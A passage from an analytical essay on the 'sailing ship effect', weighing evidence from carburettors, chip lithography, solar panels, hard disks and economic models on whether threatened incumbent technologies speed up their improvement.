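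The British electricity industry's collapse in the 1880s complicates the timing further. If the threat from electricity peaked in 1882, British gas companies were under less pressure from it when the mantle arrived than the date of Edison's lamp suggests.

### Petrol and diesel engines

Of these examples, only car engines have a systematic yearly count, and it covers patents rather than performance. Sick and colleagues searched a global database for patents filed between 1985 and 2012 and found 62,422 patent families, each covering a single invention. About half concerned combustion engines, a third battery cars, 14% hybrids and 2% fuel cells.

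The combustion engine's share of these patents fell from more than 90% in 1985 to about 60% in 1995, as interest in battery cars grew. It then stayed between 60% and 70% until 2008, while the battery cars' share fell from nearly 40% to about 20%. The yearly number of combustion patents also rose over this period, reaching 2,445 in 2008, compared with 1,019 for battery cars. Combustion patents then levelled off, and battery patents overtook them within two years. Sick and colleagues conclude that a temporary sailing ship effect occurred between about 1995 and 2008.

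The order of events fits that conclusion poorly. The paper dates the first strong pressure for electric cars to 1990, when California began to require zero-emission vehicles. But it also cites research showing that growth in alternative technologies slowed after 1995 and that manufacturers withdrew some electric models. So work on combustion engines intensified while electric cars were faltering, and the number of combustion patents stayed flat when battery patents surged after 2008. One would expect the opposite if fear of electric cars drove the work.

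A simpler explanation is that carmakers were dividing limited research budgets between the two technologies. When electric cars disappointed them in the late 1990s, they moved money back to combustion engines, and when batteries looked promising again, they put the extra money into batteries. This would produce the pattern in the patents without any sailing ship effect. Firms may instead have taken several years to respond to the threat of 1990, and yearly counts alone can't distinguish a slow response from a return to familiar work.

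Regulation is another possible cause. Limits on exhaust emissions give firms a reason to improve combustion engines even if nobody can build a competitive electric car. Patents on tyres or seats would be a useful comparison, because the same firms file them under the same patent rules but electric motors don't threaten either product. If seat patents also rose sharply after 1995, much of the rise in engine patents would reflect a general increase in patenting.

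Classifying hybrids differently could also change the result. Sick and colleagues count them as new technology, although they say that one common type, in which both the engine and the motor drive the wheels, could count as old. Hybrid patents rose more steeply from 2006. If many of them described better petrol engines for hybrid cars, work on the incumbent may have continued to grow after 2008 but been counted as new technology. On the published figures, though, work on the combustion engine did not speed up when its rival became most threatening.

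### Telephone wires

Filatrella and De Liso give a more recent example, the contest between copper cables and optical fibre for carrying data. Around 2010, when fibre services were just beginning to spread in Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom put the maximum download speed of broadband over traditional copper networks at 24 megabits per second in its *Review of the wholesale local access market*. Some years later, as Gazettabyte reported in *Sckipio improves G.fast's speed, reach and density*, the chip company Sckipio demonstrated 1,000 megabits per second over telephone wire, which is about 42 times as fast.

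However, copper had been improving at least as quickly before fibre arrived. Dial-up modems in the late 1990s carried about 0.056 megabits per second over the same kind of wire, so the maximum speed had already risen more than 400-fold in roughly a decade. The later gain looks like a burst of progress only if we ignore the earlier one.

The wires in Sckipio's demonstration were also only 300 metres long, and the standard it used, G.fast, was specified for 100 metres. A signal weakens as it travels along copper, particularly at the high frequencies that fast connections need, so a shorter wire is faster even with the same equipment. Fibre covered the rest of the route, up to the box at the end of the street, so copper became faster partly because network operators had replaced most of it. This counts as spillover under the wider definition and as a mild form of absorption. A fair measure of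 copper's own progress would hold the length of wire constant.

### Ice, solar panels and hard disks

The natural ice trade is another favourite example. Merchants who cut ice from frozen lakes and shipped it to warm cities became much more efficient. But the trade's most famous invention, Nathaniel Wyeth's horse-drawn ice cutter, dates from the 1820s, decades before anyone sold machine-made ice in quantity. Refrigeration may have prompted later improvements, but rising sales or larger harvests don't show that it did, because population growth and the railways were expanding the market for ice in the same years.

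Crystalline silicon solar panels look like a stronger case. In the mid-2000s, many investors expected thin-film panels, which use far less material, to undercut them. The price of silicon panels had barely fallen for several years, but between 2008 and 2012 it dropped by roughly three-quarters, or about 29% a year.

Much of the change came from the price of purified silicon. A shortage had pushed it to hundreds of dollars a kilogram by 2008, and it fell to a few tens of dollars once new refineries opened. The shortage made thin film look attractive and held back price cuts on silicon panels. Its end would therefore have made silicon panels seem to improve faster just after thin film became a threat, even if no one was responding to thin film. Large new factories in China and subsidies in Europe added to this effect. Price is a poor measure of technical progress when the cost of an input swings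 this much.

Hard disks, by contrast, improved more slowly as their rival spread. In the mid-2000s, makers were increasing the amount of data they could store on a given area of disk by around 40% a year. In the 2010s, as flash memory displaced hard disks from laptops, the rate fell well below 20%. The makers had a strong reason to respond and worked for years on new recording methods, but they were running into a physical limit, because very small magnetic regions lose their data too easily. Progress might have slowed even more without flash, but a forecast that the threat would lift the rate above its old trend would have been badly wrong.

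The table lists the six contests with some usable information about the periods before and after the threat. Only the hard-disk figures are yearly rates of technical improvement for both periods.

| Incumbent and rival | When the threat became credible | Before | After | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leblanc soda, Solvay soda | 1864 to the 1880s | Wasted acid and sulphur | Works sold both; no yearly rate known | Pollution law, demand for bleach |
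| Gas light, electric light | 1879–1882 | About 10 candlepower | Six times as bright | University chemistry, competition from kerosene |
| Combustion cars, battery cars (Sick and colleagues) | 1990, and again about 2008 | Patent share fell from over 90% to about 60% | Share held until 2008, then the yearly count went flat | Emission rules, fuel prices |
| Copper wire, optical fibre | About 2010 | Over 400-fold gain in a decade | About 42-fold gain, on short wires | Fibre replaced most of the route |
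| Silicon panels, thin film | Mid-2000s | Price roughly flat | Price fell about 29% a year | Cheaper silicon, larger factories, subsidies |
| Hard disks, flash memory | About 2010 | Density rose about 40% a year | Well under 20% a year | Physical limits |

### Why more examples wouldn't settle it

Even if all the familiar examples held up, they couldn't show how common the effect is, because people choose which cases to write about, and an old technology's comeback makes a better story than its decline.

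Suppose that 100 incumbents face a rival and 10 of them speed up because of it. Historians write about 8 of those 10, and about 4 of the other 90. Two-thirds of the published cases then show the effect, although it occurred in only one contest in ten. In general,

odds in the published cases = true odds × (chance of writing up a comeback ÷ chance of writing up a quiet decline).

The true odds here are 1 to 9 and the ratio in brackets is 18, so the published odds are 2 to 1. Nobody knows the real ratio, so nobody can work out the true frequency from the published cases.

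Coincidences make the problem worse. If an established technology has a burst of improvement at random about once every 50 years, it has a one-in-three chance of at least one burst in the 20 years after a rival appears. Among 100 such technologies, about 33 would seem to have responded even if rivals had no effect. A historian could therefore collect many examples in which the improvement followed the rival only by chance.

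There can also be a bias in the opposite direction. Edgerton (2008), in *Invention*, complains that historians have covered the invention of only some of the technologies that later succeeded. Rivals that failed are therefore largely missing from the literature. If an incumbent improved so quickly that its rival never gained a foothold, few people would now remember the contest, and the strongest examples of the effect might be among those nobody has studied. A study would reduce both biases if it listed rivals when they first looked promising, before anyone knew which would win, and then followed the incumbents in every contest.

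### A pattern that holds only sometimes

De Liso and colleagues give the most developed defence of the effect in their 2021 paper, and their defence doesn't depend on the effect being universal. They studied several contests between old and new technologies in depth and tried to turn a loosely used phrase into an analytical tool. They used what the economists Nelson and Winter called appreciative theorising, which means building an explanation in words from close knowledge of cases, before or alongside a formal model.

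The related models help explain when the effect should appear. Filatrella and De Liso describe it as something economists "sometimes" observe and vary three conditions in their simulations. The incumbent's research must yield enough improvement for the money, the technology must have room to improve before it reaches a physical limit, and interest rates must be low enough for the investment to pay off. Hard disks in the 2010s struggled to find room to improve, while gas lighting in 1880 turned out to have plenty.

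Old technologies can also survive without improving. *On delayed technological shifts* (Filatrella, 2011) includes a "memory effect", which covers users' reluctance to switch and the advantage of already being widespread. Writers often treat an old technology's long survival as a sign that it improved in response to a rival, but habit, existing pipes and paid-for factories could partly explain why Leblanc soda and gas lighting lasted for decades after their rivals appeared.

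Howells thinks the effect is rare if it happens at all, and its defenders say that it happens sometimes, so they could both be right. The disagreement is about particular cases, especially sail, where De Liso and colleagues found the effect in 2023 and Mendonça had found none. Close study of selected contests can show how the effect works, but not how often it occurs.

Forecasters could use the conditions only if they could judge them in advance, and the room for improvement is particularly hard to judge. An engineer in 1880 who thought of gas lighting as an open flame would have expected little more from it, but one who remembered limelight might have guessed that a flame could make a solid glow more brightly than the flame itself, and so set the limit much higher.

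## What do studies of whole industries show?

Studies of whole industries show that threatened incumbents often improve enough to delay their rivals, sometimes by a year and sometimes by a decade. The evidence that the threat made them improve faster than before is much weaker. The two most informative cases are carburettors, which lost the car market to electronic fuel injection, and the machines that print circuits on silicon chips. Researchers followed every company that made carburettors and all ten new generations of chip-printing machine that appeared between 1972 and 2009, including those that failed. This avoids some of the bias in collections of famous comebacks, although researchers still chose which industries to study.

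### When did fuel injection become a threat?

A petrol engine needs fuel and air in the right proportions. In a carburettor, air speeds up as it passes through a narrow throat, its pressure drops, and the lower pressure draws in fuel. An injection system pumps fuel through valves, and in the electronic version a control unit sets how long the valves stay open. Electronic injection controls the mixture much more precisely, but its sensors and electronics were expensive and unreliable for many years.

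It is hard to date when fuel injection became a threat to the carburettor. According to Ate Up With Motor's *Electrojector and D-Jetronic*, engineers at the German supplier Bosch had been working on electronically controlled injection since 1956. General Motors sold a mechanical injection system as an expensive option on the Corvette until 1965. By then the industry had concluded that injection of either kind cost too much for too little benefit, except in a few high-end European cars. dstrohl (2021) writes in *How Long Did the Carburetor Hold Out Against Fuel Injection* that electronic injection had largely replaced the carburettor by the late 1980s, with most of the change coming in the previous ten years.

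The late 1970s are a sensible date for when carburettors faced a credible threat in the mass market. But a carburettor maker that watched Bosch closely had two decades of warning, so it may have started to respond earlier.

### An average can rise without any engineering

The management scholar Daniel Snow called the carburettor's late burst of improvement a "last gasp", and discussed the wider pattern in the *Harvard Business Review* in January 2008. His research pointed to selection and spillover as explanations. The conventional explanation, according to Rita McGrath's summary of the article, was that managers had invested urgently in the old technology once they felt threatened.

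Selection alone can produce a large apparent improvement. If every car has a carburettor, and half travel 30 miles per gallon and half 15, the average is 22.5. If the makers of the 15-mile cars then switch to fuel injection, only the 30-mile cars still have carburettors, and the average for carburetted cars rises to 30. That is a gain of a third, even though the remaining carburettors are the same as before.

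Spread over five years, this gain would look like an improvement of 5.9% a year. It would look larger if the analyst averaged fuel used per mile, which better measures the fuel a fleet burns. Two cars that use 1/30 and 1/15 of a gallon per mile average 1/20, or 20 miles per gallon, so the same switch would raise the figure by half, to 30.

An analyst who knows which cars switched can separate the two sources of change. Group the cars by type, and let s be each type's share of the incumbent's sales and p its performance. Then

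change in average = sum of (new s × change in p) + sum of (change in s × old p).

The first sum is improvement in the types that still use the old technology, and the second is selection. If the cars that get 30 miles per gallon also improve to 33, the average rises by 10.5, from 22.5 to 33. The first sum is 1 × 3 = 3 and the second is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so improvement in the cars themselves accounts for less than a third of the rise.

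Selection can also work in the other direction. If the most efficient cars had switched to injection first, the average for carburetted cars would have fallen even while the carburettors improved. The direction depends on which buyers adopt the rival first, who may be those the incumbent serves worst or those who can afford the rival.

McGrath describes a second form of retreat, in which a company gives up some markets, concentrates on the rest, and learns to serve them better. Here the product itself improves. Holding the mix of cars constant would remove the gain from the first form of retreat but keep the gain from the second.

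Profits can be misleading in the same way as fuel economy. When small mills that melted scrap took over the cheap end of the steel market, the large traditional mills were left with the more profitable products, and their results improved. McGrath notes that the improvement didn't last and the industry eventually went through a massive restructuring.

### What carburettors borrowed

Snow's other mechanism was spillover. According to CBS News' *When Does Your Product Need to Die?*, Snow said the carburettor lasted longer because it incorporated technology from electronic fuel injection.

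The best-known hybrid was the feedback carburettor. A sensor in the exhaust measured how much oxygen was left after combustion, and a computer used the reading to adjust the carburettor's mixture many times a minute. Bosch's oxygen sensor first went on sale in the 1970s, in a Volvo with fuel injection. Carburettor makers could therefore use a part that someone else had developed for the rival technology, which cost much less than inventing one.

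Pollution law also played a role. The three-way catalytic converter, which American carmakers adopted widely around 1981, removes the three main exhaust pollutants only when the mixture stays very close to 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel. An ordinary carburettor can't hold the mixture that steady, so carmakers had to fit either injection or a computer-controlled ("feedback") carburettor. The law therefore pushed them towards both the rival and a better version of the incumbent in the same years. Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) explains that judging the role of regulation requires asking whether the technology would have appeared without it. For the feedback carburettor, we have to ask this about both injection and regulation, since the sensor might have come later without injection and few carmakers would have paid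 for it without the emissions rules.

### Did the companies' own efforts matter?

Snow later revised the argument with Nathan Furr, another management scholar, and they tested it on the whole carburettor industry over twenty years in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* (Furr and Snow 2012). Earlier research had mostly concluded that threatened companies respond rigidly and cling to a doomed technology. Furr and Snow argue instead that the companies' efforts to "innovate, reallocate, and recombine" produced the last gasp. Reallocating and recombining correspond roughly to selection and spillover, although here the companies choose them rather than just benefit from them. Adding innovation restores some of the deliberate effort that Snow had played down in 2008.

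In *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, Furr and Snow (2024) then compared all the carburettor makers between 1979 and 1992, distinguishing those that extended the old technology, those that built hybrids, and those that retreated to niches. These strategies improved product performance, delayed the switch to fuel injection, and helped many of the companies survive.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, a summary of this research for managers, gives more detail:

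- Companies that concentrated on improving carburettors made faster performance gains than they had before electronic injection.
- At companies that built hybrids, ordinary carburettors improved more slowly, but the hybrids themselves performed better.
- Together, the improvements slowed the adoption of injection by about 25%, or one year. About 18% of car models kept their carburettors for an extra year.

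Of the findings in this literature, the first of these results comes closest to direct evidence of acceleration. It compares the established technology's progress before and after the rival arrived, which was mostly not possible in the sailing ship studies. It also comes from the companies that were trying hardest to improve the old technology.

The difference between the two groups of companies also suggests that a company's choices influenced how fast its carburettors improved. Fuel prices and emissions rules affected all the companies. If these alone had caused the improvement, carburettors should have improved at similar rates in both groups, unless the groups served different customers.

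However, it doesn't isolate the rival's effect, because both groups faced the rival. Suppose that, after injection arrived, carburettors improved by 5% a year at companies that extended them and 2% at companies that built hybrids, and that they would have improved by 4% at both without a rival. Injection would have raised the rate by one percentage point at the first group and lowered it by two at the second. If the two groups had equal sales, ordinary carburettors as a whole would have improved more slowly because of the threat. The industry's overall rate could rise or fall, depending on how many companies chose each strategy.

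The companies also chose their strategies for reasons that could affect the outcome. A company whose engineers had just found a promising carburettor design would be more likely to extend the old technology, and its product would then improve quickly regardless of its view of fuel injection. According to INSEAD Knowledge, companies that extended the carburettor also ended up with a much smaller and more specialised group of customers. Selection may therefore account for some of their faster gains.

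Ordinary carburettors progressed more slowly at companies that built hybrids, which seems at odds with the spillback of knowledge from injection that Furr and Snow found at such companies in 2015. Both findings can be true if most of the benefit went into the hybrids and the ordinary models got less attention. In that case, analysts will find that spillover sped up the incumbent if they count the feedback carburettor as a carburettor, but that the incumbent slowed if they count it as a separate technology. The same classification problem affected the patents on hybrid cars.

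Hybrids also seem to have helped companies eventually switch to fuel injection. The 2015 study found that companies with better hybrids later made better fuel-injection products, and the later summary reports that building hybrids made a company more likely to survive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hybrid Trap* is much more critical of hybrids in general. It argues that mature companies often produce compromised products because they won't commit to the new technology, which leaves them vulnerable to newcomers. Carburettor makers may have had an unusual advantage, because a part borrowed from injection could improve the product they already sold.

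### All cars were becoming more efficient

The main difficulty with using fuel economy to measure progress in cars is that nearly everything else about them was improving too. MacKenzie (2013), in *Fuel Economy Regulations and Efficiency Technology Improvements in U.S. Cars Since 1975*, estimated how quickly technology would have cut fuel use if cars had kept the same size, performance and features. Fuel use would have fallen by an average of 5% a year from 1975 to 1990 and 2% a year afterwards. By 2009, this would have roughly tripled fuel economy. Instead, buyers got much of the benefit as faster and better-equipped cars.

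Much of this improvement came from changes unrelated to how fuel entered the engine. MacKenzie estimates that lighter materials and more efficient layouts, such as front-wheel drive, made new cars about 790 kilograms lighter than they would otherwise have been. A lighter car with the same carburettor uses less fuel. An average carburetted car would have become about 70% more efficient between 1979 and 1990 just by matching the industry's improvement of 5% a year.

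MacKenzie also tested two possible causes of the rapid progress, and found some evidence that high fuel prices sped it up but little or none that stricter fuel economy standards did. The second major oil price shock came in 1979, the year Furr and Snow's later study begins, so a carburettor maker that worked harder after 1979 may have been reacting to customers who wanted to save petrol.

The 5% figure is approximate. *Quantifying efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars from 1975–2009* (2015) notes that earlier studies had produced widely varying estimates. More importantly, the figure describes whole cars, including those with fuel injection. Subtracting it from the progress of carburetted cars would therefore remove some of fuel injection's own contribution along with the shared causes.

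A better comparison would use car models that were sold with either a carburettor or injection in the same year. The two versions share a body, a gearbox and usually most of an engine, so lighter materials would help both equally. If the carburetted version closed part of the gap from one year to the next, the carburettor would have improved relative to its rival. To show that carburettors had started improving faster, a researcher would also need data from before injection became a threat.

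### What a one-year delay means

A forecaster can use the estimated delay even if its cause is uncertain. If adoption ran at three-quarters of its normal speed, every stage took a third longer, and a one-year delay implies that a typical switch took four years instead of three. If the 25% means that the transition took 25% longer, a typical switch took five years instead of four. In both cases the incumbent's response delayed displacement but didn't prevent it.

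The year also includes any delay that the carburettor's ordinary progress would have caused without extra effort. It is an average across an industry, and carburettors lasted much longer in some niches. Adner and Snow argue that a new technology can reveal differences between users that nobody needed to notice when there was only one product. Some users value something that the rival does badly, and the incumbent can continue to serve them.

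*Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies* (Klein, 2009) includes two of their examples. Hospitals kept one-way pagers because their low-powered signals work better around complex medical equipment and interfere with it less. Many audiophiles still prefer the sound of vinyl records. Neither technology had to improve to keep these users. A forecast that cheap mobile phones would replace pagers would have been right about most people but wrong about hospitals, so a forecast of displacement should state which uses it covers.

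### How a chip printer improves

Lithography is the step in chip-making that prints the pattern of a circuit. Light passes through a patterned plate called a mask, and a lens focuses the image onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called a resist. The finer the lines a machine can print, the more transistors fit on a chip. The smallest line is approximately

R = k × λ ÷ NA.

λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k covers the rest of the process, mainly the mask, the resist and the way the light strikes the mask. A smaller R is better, so engineers can improve a machine by shortening the wavelength, increasing NA or reducing k.

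Many new generations of lithography used a shorter wavelength. Firms could respond by improving the old generation's lenses, masks and resists. The table shows how much such improvements can help. It uses the real wavelengths of two generations that competed from the late 1980s, but round numbers for the lens and the process.

| Machine | λ (nanometres) | NA | k | Finest line (nanometres) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
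| Incumbent when the rival arrives | 365 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 730 |
| Rival on arrival | 248 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 496 |
| Incumbent with a wider lens | 365 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 487 |
| Incumbent with a wider lens and better mask and resist | 365 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 365 |
| Rival with all the same improvements | 248 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 248 |

A better lens alone lets the incumbent cancel the rival's initial advantage. But the rival can eventually use the same kinds of improvement, and then it leads by the ratio of the wavelengths again. Improving the incumbent gives its users more time, and the amount depends largely on how long the rival takes to catch up on lenses, masks and resists.

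Raising a lens's numerical aperture (NA) also makes production harder, because the depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of NA. Going from 0.40 to 0.60 reduces that depth by more than half, so the wafer must be flatter and the machine must focus more precisely. An old technology can therefore have much less room to improve in a factory than in theory.

### Four kinds of contest

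*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) uses the history of lithography to explain why some new technologies take over quickly and others take decades. Three of the ten new generations it studies never became dominant. For the others, it relates the speed of takeover to whether the rival's complements were ready and how much room the incumbent had to improve.

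Kapoor and Adner (2016) make the same argument to managers in *Right Tech, Wrong Time*. An electric car needs a network of charging stations as well as a good battery, so a company that looks only at the car will expect the switch too soon. The old technology's complements can also improve, which sometimes keeps it in use longer.

The two conditions give four combinations:

| | Incumbent has little room to improve | Incumbent has plenty of room to improve |
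| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival's complements are ready | "Creative destruction": the rival takes over quickly, in three years on average in lithography | "Robust coexistence": the rival gains ground, but the incumbent improves and both stay in use for some time |
| Rival's complements are not ready | "Illusion of resilience": the incumbent keeps its market without improving much, then loses it quickly once the complements arrive | "Robust resilience": the incumbent keeps improving while the rival waits, and takeover is slowest; one case took eleven years |

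In the lower-left combination, an incumbent may have kept nearly all its users for ten years only because part of the rival's supply chain is missing, so it can look more secure than it is. This was partly true of the carburettor in the 1960s. Fuel injection needed cheap and reliable electronics, and carburettor sales were a poor guide to how fast the market would change once carmakers could buy those electronics.

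The shift from 365 to 248 nanometre light is an example of missing complements. The mercury lamps in existing machines produced little light at the shorter wavelength, so the new machines needed lasers. The established resists absorbed too much of that light, so chemists had to develop a different kind, and traces of ammonia-like gases in the factory air could ruin patterns printed in the new resist. A machine that printed finer lines in a laboratory was of little use to a chipmaker until suppliers solved these problems.

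The pattern in takeover times is clear, but ten contests divided among four combinations leave only a few in each, so a handful of additional cases might shrink or widen the difference between three and eleven years. Averaging only the completed takeovers also leaves out the three rivals that never took over. With a sample of ten, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to six in ten. Even that range assumes that the contests were independent, but several rivals competed against the same incumbent at about the same time.

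The kind of rival also matters. Moving to a slightly shorter wavelength keeps most of the existing method, including lenses and light-sensitive resists, while printing with X-rays or writing the pattern with an electron beam changes much more. Neither X-rays nor electron beams became the main way of printing chips, although electron beams became the standard tool for making masks and so complemented the technology they might have replaced. Someone forecasting the displacement of a whole paradigm should give such radical rivals more weight than the overall average does.

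### The last resort

Adner and Kapoor offer an explanation for the old technology's late improvement that doesn't depend on its producers responding to the threat. Chipmakers wanted finer lines every few years, so when the next generation of machines was late, they and their suppliers got more out of the old one. In this account, the improvement is a "last resort" for users whose preferred technology isn't ready.

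This reverses part of the sailing ship argument, because the rival's delay, rather than its strength, gives people a reason to improve the incumbent. If nobody had proposed a rival, chipmakers would have had the same reason to improve the machines they owned, and possibly a stronger one.

The prospect of a rival might slow the incumbent technology at first. A lens maker that expects a new generation of technology within two years has little reason to develop a better lens for the old one. If the new generation is late, the company resumes the postponed work and progress speeds up. A chart would then show a burst of improvement after the rival's arrival, even though the rival had mainly delayed the work.

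The generation of machines that came after the study period supports the last-resort explanation. Extreme ultraviolet machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the incumbent. The Dutch company ASML delivered prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019, mostly because a powerful enough light source took so long to develop. In the meantime, chipmakers extended the incumbent technology by exposing each layer several times, so that the lines from one exposure fell between those from another. ASML sold both kinds of machine, so it had little reason to defend the old one against the new one, and its customers needed the improvements either way.

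### Extension without acceleration

The lithography study measures how much an old generation improved only after its rival entered the market. That is the right measure for explaining how long a takeover lasts, but it can't show whether the old generation accelerated. Imagine an incumbent that prints lines of 1,000 nanometres when the rival arrives and 500 six years later, so that its lines become about 11% finer each year. Its earlier record could be any of these:

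| Finest line six years before the rival arrived | Yearly reduction before | Yearly reduction after | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 nanometres | 17% | 11% | Slowed |
| 2,000 nanometres | 11% | 11% | No change |
| 1,400 nanometres | 5% | 11% | Accelerated |

The incumbent extends its life equally in all three cases, and only the last is consistent with a sailing ship effect.

The industry's overall record makes the first two cases quite plausible. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had features of about 10,000 nanometres, and its 2008 chips belonged to the "45-nanometre" generation. These labels are only a loose guide to actual feature size, but they imply a reduction of around 14% a year for 37 years. So an old generation of machines could improve rapidly after a rival arrived and still fall short of the industry's usual pace.

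Measuring improvement only after entry also makes it harder to separate cause from effect. An incumbent with plenty of room to improve can hold off its rival for longer, as the framework predicts. But an incumbent that survives for eleven years because the rival's resist isn't ready also has more time to improve than one that loses its market in three. Total improvement would be greater in the longer contests even if room to improve had no effect on their length. Using the yearly rate, or the gain in the first two years after entry, would reduce this problem.

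To make a forecast, an analyst would need to estimate the room for improvement before the contest is over. Such an estimate can be wrong even in lithography, where the formula gives apparent limits in advance. NA can't exceed 1 when there is air between the lens and the wafer, and k can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Engineers got around the first limit by putting water between the lens and the wafer, which raised NA to about 1.35, and the second by using repeated exposures to produce finer patterns than a single one allows.

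Chipmakers had planned to move from 193-nanometre light to 157-nanometre light, which required lenses of calcium fluoride crystal that were very hard to make. Water shortens the wavelength of 193-nanometre light to about 134 nanometres, which is below 157, and works with familiar lens materials. This led the industry to largely abandon the 157-nanometre machines by the mid-2000s. The use of water could be classed as an extension of the incumbent or as another new generation, but a forecaster who had treated a numerical aperture of 1 as the incumbent's limit would have predicted the wrong winner.

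## Does a rival give firms a reason to invest more in the old technology?

A rival gives firms a reason to invest more in the old technology mainly when they expect the rival to take over slowly. Each improvement becomes more valuable because it can keep customers who might otherwise switch, but it has fewer years to pay for itself, and either effect can outweigh the other. Economic models and studies of competing firms suggest that the incentive to invest is strongest when the two competitors are about equally good, and that it can disappear once one is far ahead.

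### More money a year, for fewer years

Suppose a company earns 40 million a year from an established product. Without a rival, an improvement would let it charge slightly more, adding 2 million a year for 15 years, or 30 million in total. Then a rival appears, and 15% of the customers will leave unless the company makes the improvement. Keeping them is worth 6 million a year. If the rival takes over after 4 years anyway, the improvement returns 24 million, less than it would have without the threat, but if the takeover takes 8 years, the improvement returns 48 million. These totals do not discount later earnings.

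The break-even point is five years, but whether the threat changes what the company does also depends on the cost of the improvement:

| Cost of the improvement | No rival (returns 30 million) | Takeover in 4 years (returns 24 million) | Takeover in 8 years (returns 48 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million | Invest | Invest | Invest |
| 27 million | Invest | Don't invest | Invest |
| 40 million | Don't invest | Don't invest | Invest |

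The company makes the cheapest improvement in every case, so tripling that improvement's yearly value doesn't change the company's decision. A slow rival speeds up progress only by making some expensive projects worthwhile, and a fast rival can prevent projects the company would otherwise have carried out.

Managers rarely know how soon a new technology will take over. Birkinshaw (2023), in *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies*, points out that firms easily get these decisions wrong, partly because it is uncertain how quickly an emerging technology is developing. In the example, a company that thinks the new technology is equally likely to take over in 4 or 8 years expects a return of 36 million, more than the 30 million it would get without a rival. If it gave the slower takeover only a one-in-four chance, its expected return would be the same as without a rival.

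Discounting makes the threat look more favourable to investment, because a company that wants quick returns puts less weight on the distant income that the rival destroys. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the improvement is worth about 15 million without a rival, 19 million with a takeover in 4 years and 32 million with a takeover in 8. Even the 4-year takeover raises the return at any discount rate above roughly 4.5%.

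### A model of two competing technologies

The economists De Liso and Filatrella have modelled this contest formally since the 1990s. Their first version, *On technology competition* (Filatrella and De Liso, 1999), assumed that the old technology's owner does research to delay the loss of its market for as long as possible. In *On Technology Competition* (De Liso and Filatrella, 2008), both sides choose their research spending to get the best return, and the paper illustrates the effect with a single set of numbers. The 2019 simulations by Filatrella and De Liso vary the numbers in the same model to find out when the incumbent holds out.

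The model has one firm for each technology. Prices, production costs and the size of the market are fixed, so the firms compete only on performance. Call the incumbent's performance A and the rival's B. Three equations describe the incumbent, and the rival has a matching set:

market share = A ÷ (A + B)

A next period = A + γ × R × exp(−M ÷ (M − A))

profit next period = V × (share next period) − (1 + r) × R

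R is the firm's research spending, and γ is how efficiently the firm turns that spending into performance. M is the physical limit of the technology, and the exponential term makes progress more expensive as A approaches M. V is the profit available in the whole market before research costs, and r is the interest rate on the money the firm borrows for research.

A small gain in A raises the incumbent's share by B ÷ (A + B)² for each unit gained. The incumbent therefore does some research whenever

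V × γ × exp(−M ÷ (M − A)) × B ÷ (A + B)² > 1 + r.

The left side is what the first unit of research spending earns, and the right side is what it costs. The rival enters only through B ÷ (A + B)². With the incumbent's performance fixed at 1, the effect of the rival's strength is easy to calculate:

| Rival's performance | Incumbent's market share | Share gained from a 1% improvement (percentage points) |
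| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.08 |

An improvement to the old technology wins the most customers when the two technologies are about equally good. It wins few when the rival is still poor, because hardly anyone is tempted to leave, or when the rival is far better, because hardly anyone will come back.

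In the main simulation, the rival's physical limit is five times the incumbent's, and both firms have the same research efficiency (2.55) and pay 5% interest. The incumbent ends at 0.179 and the rival at 0.212, so the rival wins. Both stop well short of their limits of 1 and 5 because the next improvement would cost more than it earns.

The incumbent stays ahead permanently if the rival's research efficiency is below about 2, or if the rival pays more than about 25% interest while the incumbent pays 5%. Either handicap makes the rival's progress roughly a fifth or a quarter more expensive, enough to cancel a fivefold advantage in potential. That advantage matters so little because the rival gets only about 4% of the way to its higher limit. A start-up with the better technology could lose because lenders consider it risky and charge it more interest.

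The simulations also show the sailing ship effect fading once the rival pulls ahead. As the rival's research efficiency rises towards 2, the incumbent's final performance rises too. Beyond 2 the rival is ahead, and making it stronger still discourages the incumbent, but only slightly. The equations imply that raising the rival's limit from equal to the incumbent's to five times as high lowers the incumbent's final performance by only about half a percent.

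None of these numbers comes from a real industry, and two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for a forecaster. Each firm looks only one period ahead, so the model leaves out how much a rival shortens the incumbent's future. A rival that will take over in 2 years leads to the same research spending as one that will need 20, if they perform equally well today. The model also holds prices and the market fixed. The incumbent therefore does no research before the rival appears, because it already has every customer and can't charge more for a better product.

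Treating each technology as a single firm exaggerates the incentive in another way. If an improvement delays the takeover by a year, every company selling the old technology gains a year of sales. A sole producer would get all of that benefit, but one of twenty carburettor makers would get only its share and might leave the others to pay for the research. The carburettor makers were also already competing with one another, so they had reasons to improve their products before fuel injection threatened them.

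### Does competition make firms innovate?

Economists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether firms innovate more when they face more competition. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces the main arguments. Joseph Schumpeter emphasised that competition reduces the profits an innovator can expect. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from innovating than an outsider, because some of its new profits only replace profits it already earns. If a monopolist earning 10 million could earn 14 million with a new product, it would gain 4 million, while an outsider would gain the full 14 million.

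Aghion, Bloom and colleagues combined these arguments in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In their model, competition encourages firms to innovate when they are level with their rivals and discourages them when they have fallen behind. A firm's incentive depends on the difference between its profit before and after innovating. Suppose that two equal firms earn 3 million each and that either could earn 8 million by getting ahead. If tougher competition cuts those profits to 1 million and 7 million, the reward for getting ahead rises from 5 million to 6 million. But for a firm that is behind and earns nothing, the reward for catching up falls from 3 million to 1 million.

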